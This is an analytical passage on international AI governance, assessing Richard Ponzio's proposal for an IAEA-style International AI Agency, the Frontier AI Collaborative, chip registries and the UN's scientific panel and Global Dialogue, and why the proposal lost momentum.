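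In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation on 30 September 2026, Joris de Mooij argued that the inclusivity that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder. Its advantage over the G7, the OECD and the AI summits is that all countries take part on formally equal terms, but it is hard to get them beyond "the lowest common denominator". The four areas of convergence from Geneva suggest that his concern is justified.

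De Mooij thinks much depends on the months before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs will then have to seek common understandings among governments as well as write a summary. If the 118 countries can get one of their own priorities into that text in specific terms, such as a funded programme for access to computing power, they will have gained more than attendance alone could give them.

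## Whether the panel and the dialogue need an international AI agency

Ten days after governments adopted the Compact, Ponzio told Correio Sabiá that it was a "first step" and that serious institutions should come next. He already wanted one of them to be an International AI Agency, or IA2, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in the 1950s to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The new agency was meant to find out what AI companies are doing, which neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue has any right to do. The panel can tell governments what researchers know about AI, and the dialogue gives them somewhere to discuss it.

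Ponzio held this view before the Compact existed. Six months before the summit, *A breakthrough opportunity for global governance*, by Al Kuwari, Ponzio and Barakat, said that success would require governments "not only to adopt these instruments but also to build upon them". No set of non-binding principles would have satisfied him, so his verdict is weak evidence of the Compact's quality. The verdict was also only half right as a forecast. Governments turned two sentences of the Compact into working institutions in less than two years without a treaty, but neither the Compact nor Resolution 79/325 obliges AI companies to do anything.

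### How the proposal developed

In June 2023 Guterres suggested modeling a UN body for AI on the IAEA. That September, Ponzio and his co-authors took up the idea in a Stimson Center report, arguing that a small office in the UN Secretariat might lack the agility, capacity and authority to coordinate others. They also proposed that governments agree on a global framework for regulating AI, with common principles, safeguards for human rights and support for using AI in development. The agency would help put this framework into practice.

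The March 2024 article presented the agency to a wider audience, and the Stimson Center's 2024 report expanded it. In that version it has five functions:

- to campaign and raise money for AI regulation, capacity-building and wider access to AI;
- to provide "thought leadership" on AI agreements in the General Assembly, the Security Council, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the G20;
- to monitor and report on companies' safeguards and on computing power, partly through a registry of AI chips;
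- to coordinate governments, the WTO, the G20 and regional bodies on uses of AI for development;
- to connect different governance initiatives so that they can share what has worked.

The third function changed between the two reports. In 2023 the agency was to monitor safeguards "in compliance with an emerging international regulatory framework". The September 2024 report omitted that phrase and added computing power and the chip registry. This gave the agency something measurable to monitor but removed the standard by which it would judge companies. In both reports, the agency would also help develop a regulatory framework as the technology changes, making it partly responsible for the rules it monitored.

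The proposed agency would also help countries counter AI-generated disinformation and tackle the "black-box problem", meaning that people often cannot trace how an AI system reached its answer. Researchers have not solved that problem, so it is an odd duty to give a new international organisation.

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

In the 2024 design, the agency would sit between the panel and a new public-private partnership called the Frontier AI Collaborative. The panel would be a subsidiary of the agency and supply the science. The Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programmes, buy or develop advanced AI systems, and distribute them, mainly to the Global South. It would work with leading AI laboratories on suitable technology, and with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need and what stops them using AI. Gavi, which finances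 vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria inspired the proposal.

Gavi is a useful model up to a point. It combines the demand of many poor countries, which gives manufacturers a reason to supply them at lower prices, and a group of governments could buy AI services in the same way. But a clinic using an AI system needs continued access to it, as well as computing power and an internet connection, while a vaccinated child needs nothing further from the manufacturer. The costs would recur every year, and a supplier could raise its prices or withdraw.

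The arrangement also gives the agency a conflict of interest, because it would report on the safeguards of leading AI developers while supporting a partnership that needed their technology and goodwill. The IAEA also promotes the technology it inspects, but member governments pay for its assistance programmes, so it does not depend on contributions from the plant operators it inspects. In their 2025 article for IPS, Ponzio and his co-authors would have the Collaborative assist the panel instead. That would be worse, because it would tie scientists who are supposed to be independent to the firms they assess.

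The Assembly did not create the Collaborative, but it is the easiest part of Ponzio's plan to separate from the rest. Willing governments, donors and companies could start it without a treaty, a new UN agency or American approval. It would also help the 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives more than his other proposals would, because it offers them something they can use.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

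Nuclear inspection begins when a country that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons gives the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's records, and install seals and cameras where somebody might divert it. If the figures do not match or a camera stops working, the agency has grounds to ask questions, and its board can refer a serious case to the Security Council.

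In both reports, Ponzio and his co-authors note that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear material. The IAEA tracks physical materials that give off radiation, in facilities where it can place sensors, but AI has no comparable signature. A government that obstructs nuclear monitoring usually gives itself away, while an agency might never learn that a company had trained a system outside the rules. Ponzio and his co-authors also acknowledge that the IAEA has a clear mandate for safe use and non-proliferation, whereas non-proliferation in AI involves "much more gray area and debate".

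That last difference may be the most serious. Most governments accept that it is better for fewer countries to have nuclear weapons, but they do not agree that the same is true of advanced AI. The Frontier AI Collaborative exists to spread advanced AI. An agency with both tasks would have to decide which systems were safe to share and which were too dangerous, and the reports include no test for deciding this.

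A chip registry would supply some of the missing physical evidence. It could record each advanced AI chip's owner and location and flag missing shipments. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. Most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in the United States and China, so a registry could cover much of it with the cooperation of those two governments.

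But a registry would not show what the chips were doing. A data centre training a dangerous system could have the same entry as one answering customers' questions. Companies also rent out computing power remotely, so the owner of a chip may not be its user. Anyone who obtains a copy of a trained system can run it on far fewer chips than its training required. The registry would therefore provide an inventory, as nuclear inspection does, but no inspections. To inspect, the agency would need access to data centres or reliable records of what ran on them, and the 2024 report proposes neither. It also does not specify who would have to register chips or what would happen to those who refused.

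The case for an agency would be stronger if governments or companies agreed on limits to AI development. Each would want proof that the others were complying, and a public agency could provide it more credibly than a competitor could. The agency would then have a specific rule to check, which it lacks in Ponzio's texts. The technical difficulty would remain, because even an inspector with full access to a laboratory would need a measure of AI's abilities that everybody trusted.

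### Powers, money and consent

Ponzio and his co-authors describe the agency as a regulator, but its five functions are mostly those of an adviser and coordinator. It could monitor and report, yet the reports give it no right to enter a company's premises, demand documents, license a system or impose a penalty. The 2023 report says that AI operating in breach of international human rights law should be banned or suspended until adequate safeguards exist, without specifying who would order the ban. By August 2025 the authors were describing an agency that would advise the General Assembly and the Security Council.

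Even a weak agency might be worth having, because its published reports on safeguards could embarrass careless companies and help governments with few specialists of their own. But the quality of those reports would depend on information from companies, which would decide how much to provide unless national laws compelled them. The 2024 report says the agency should have enough access to check opaque systems while avoiding "operational over-reach". It does not say where to draw that line, so governments would have to negotiate it.

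The reports do not give the agency a budget either, although the 2024 report calls finance a "huge hurdle" for its development proposals. It cites the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised for climate action in 2009 and attributes the money's slow arrival partly to unrealistic hopes for private investment. The same warning applies to the Frontier AI Collaborative.

The IAEA's history partly supports Ponzio on government consent. Governments founded it in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives it most of its inspection work, took effect only in 1970. An AI agency could also start with modest tasks and gain powers once governments had agreed on rules. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA at the start, and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The 2023 report warned that the United States and China might turn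 away from global rules on AI, but it did not explain what would lead either country to accept inspection.

### The objections and Ponzio's replies

In his interview with Correio Sabiá, Ponzio raised the objection that an international body with too strong a mandate could "stifle innovation and progress". He answered that "if these technologies are well monitored and leveraged, their capabilities are immense", and that nobody could stop certain countries and companies from developing AI anyway. He compared AI to globalisation, which he said governments should manage better rather than try to avoid.

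The first half of his answer assumes that monitoring would be done well, which the critics doubt. The second half weakens his case, because an agency that cannot stop anyone from building a dangerous system offers limited protection against the military uses he finds terrifying. He could have answered more simply that an agency with no power to license or forbid anything is unlikely to stifle much.

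Ponzio and his co-authors wrote in March 2024 that the agency's design should reflect any relevant recommendations from the High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's final report, published that September, did not recommend an agency. It proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat, an option Ponzio had considered too weak. But it said governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Ponzio later cited the body's count of excluded countries twice without addressing its decision on the agency.

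Members of the group also viewed the Compact more favorably than Ponzio did. Bremmer and Schaake (2024), who both sat on the group's executive committee, wrote that the Compact proved there was still hope for cooperation among governments in a divided world. An article in The Philippine Star (2024) said the UN's first task was to get governments to agree on the nature and scale of AI's opportunities and challenges, "not to compel governance". Ponzio would accept that as a beginning, but he thinks governments should design the stronger institution at once, before a few countries settle the rules without the rest.

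Others doubt that the work needs a new organisation. The policy analyst Ryan Nabil has argued for using existing bodies. Brookings' case for a network of separate efforts is stronger against the agency than against the Dialogue, because an agency would take over tasks that others already perform. Ponzio and his co-authors partly concede the point, describing the 2024 report's development proposals, including the panel and the Collaborative, as less about adding institutions than about strengthening existing ones or ideas already under discussion. Comparing the agency's functions with what the UN has today shows how much of the proposal is still distinctive.

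| Proposed function | Who does some of it now |
|---|---|
| Campaigning and fundraising for regulation, capacity and access | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO and other UN bodies |
| Advice on international AI agreements | The scientific panel, which may brief the Assembly but may not prescribe policy |
| Monitoring safeguards and computing power | No UN body; the panel summarises existing research |
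| Coordinating uses of AI for development | Several UN agencies, including the UN Development Programme |
| Sharing lessons between governance initiatives | The Global Dialogue |

Existing bodies can also reach many countries. According to Ponzio and colleagues, by 2026, 80 countries had assessed their readiness for AI using a method developed by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, up from 60 in 2024. That leaves monitoring as the main reason to create a new agency. Governments and companies would resist monitoring more than any other function, so an agency without it would be easier to establish but hardly worth establishing.

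American opposition is the hardest obstacle to an international AI agency. Under Joe Biden the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, but it did not want a new UN agency. Under Donald Trump it has voted against the panel's members and rejected any international authority over AI. In January 2026 it also announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, as Ponzio and colleagues record. An agency could start without the United States, but it would have no access to the companies and data centres that matter most.

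Al Kuwari and colleagues foresaw some of this, writing that "pushback is to be expected" from governments and others. They thought two agreements from late 2023, the G20's New Delhi declaration and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, showed that political momentum was possible. Both are non-binding statements of the kind that Ponzio would call insufficient a few months later. They show that rival governments can agree on wording, which is much easier than agreeing to let inspectors into laboratories.

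### The agency in his later reports

Ponzio was still promoting the agency in August 2025, but it had already begun to feature less in the longer reports that his programme helps produce. The executive summary of the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2025* welcomed progress towards the panel and the Dialogue but did not call for an agency. The *Future of International Cooperation Report 2025*, from the Global Institute for Strategic Research and its partners, turned to justice, and its main global recommendations concern the international courts, the Human Rights Council and a new UN Climate Change Council. The proposal for a Climate Change Council suggests that the report still favoured new institutions, but that AI was no longer the first priority for one.

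The agency is also absent from the ten flagship commitments in the 2026 report by Ponzio and colleagues, probably because the proposal had no momentum. The UN's finances were also much worse than in 2023. Ponzio and his colleagues report that American contributions to the UN system fell from about $17 billion a year to $2 billion in 2025, and that the UN's 2026 budget abolishes 2,900 posts. Ponzio no longer gives the agency a prominent place, though this doesn't prove that he has changed his mind.

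*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an article from the National University of Singapore, also calls for a blueprint for an international AI agency and argues that companies' voluntary commitments cannot replace public authority. Ponzio and colleagues still agree with the second point, writing that voluntary guidelines and fragmented rules have "fallen short". They want governments to require human rights assessments of new technologies such as AI and biometric systems.

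They do not assess the panel or the Dialogue as the UN built them. Their scorecard gives "Minimal Progress" to an indicator on international bodies working towards AI regulation, based on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. That is strange evidence, since the panel may not prescribe policy, let alone regulate. The rating does not cover the panel's independence, its speed or its distance from any agency, all subjects of Ponzio's earlier proposals. The report came out in June 2026, just before the panel's first findings and the Geneva meeting, so it could not judge either.

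Ponzio and colleagues' main recommendation for the panel and the Dialogue is that governments work with both to build ways of assessing AI's effects on human rights into the coming review of the Compact. This is more modest than creating an agency because it requires no new institution, although governments would still have to decide what information AI companies must hand over.
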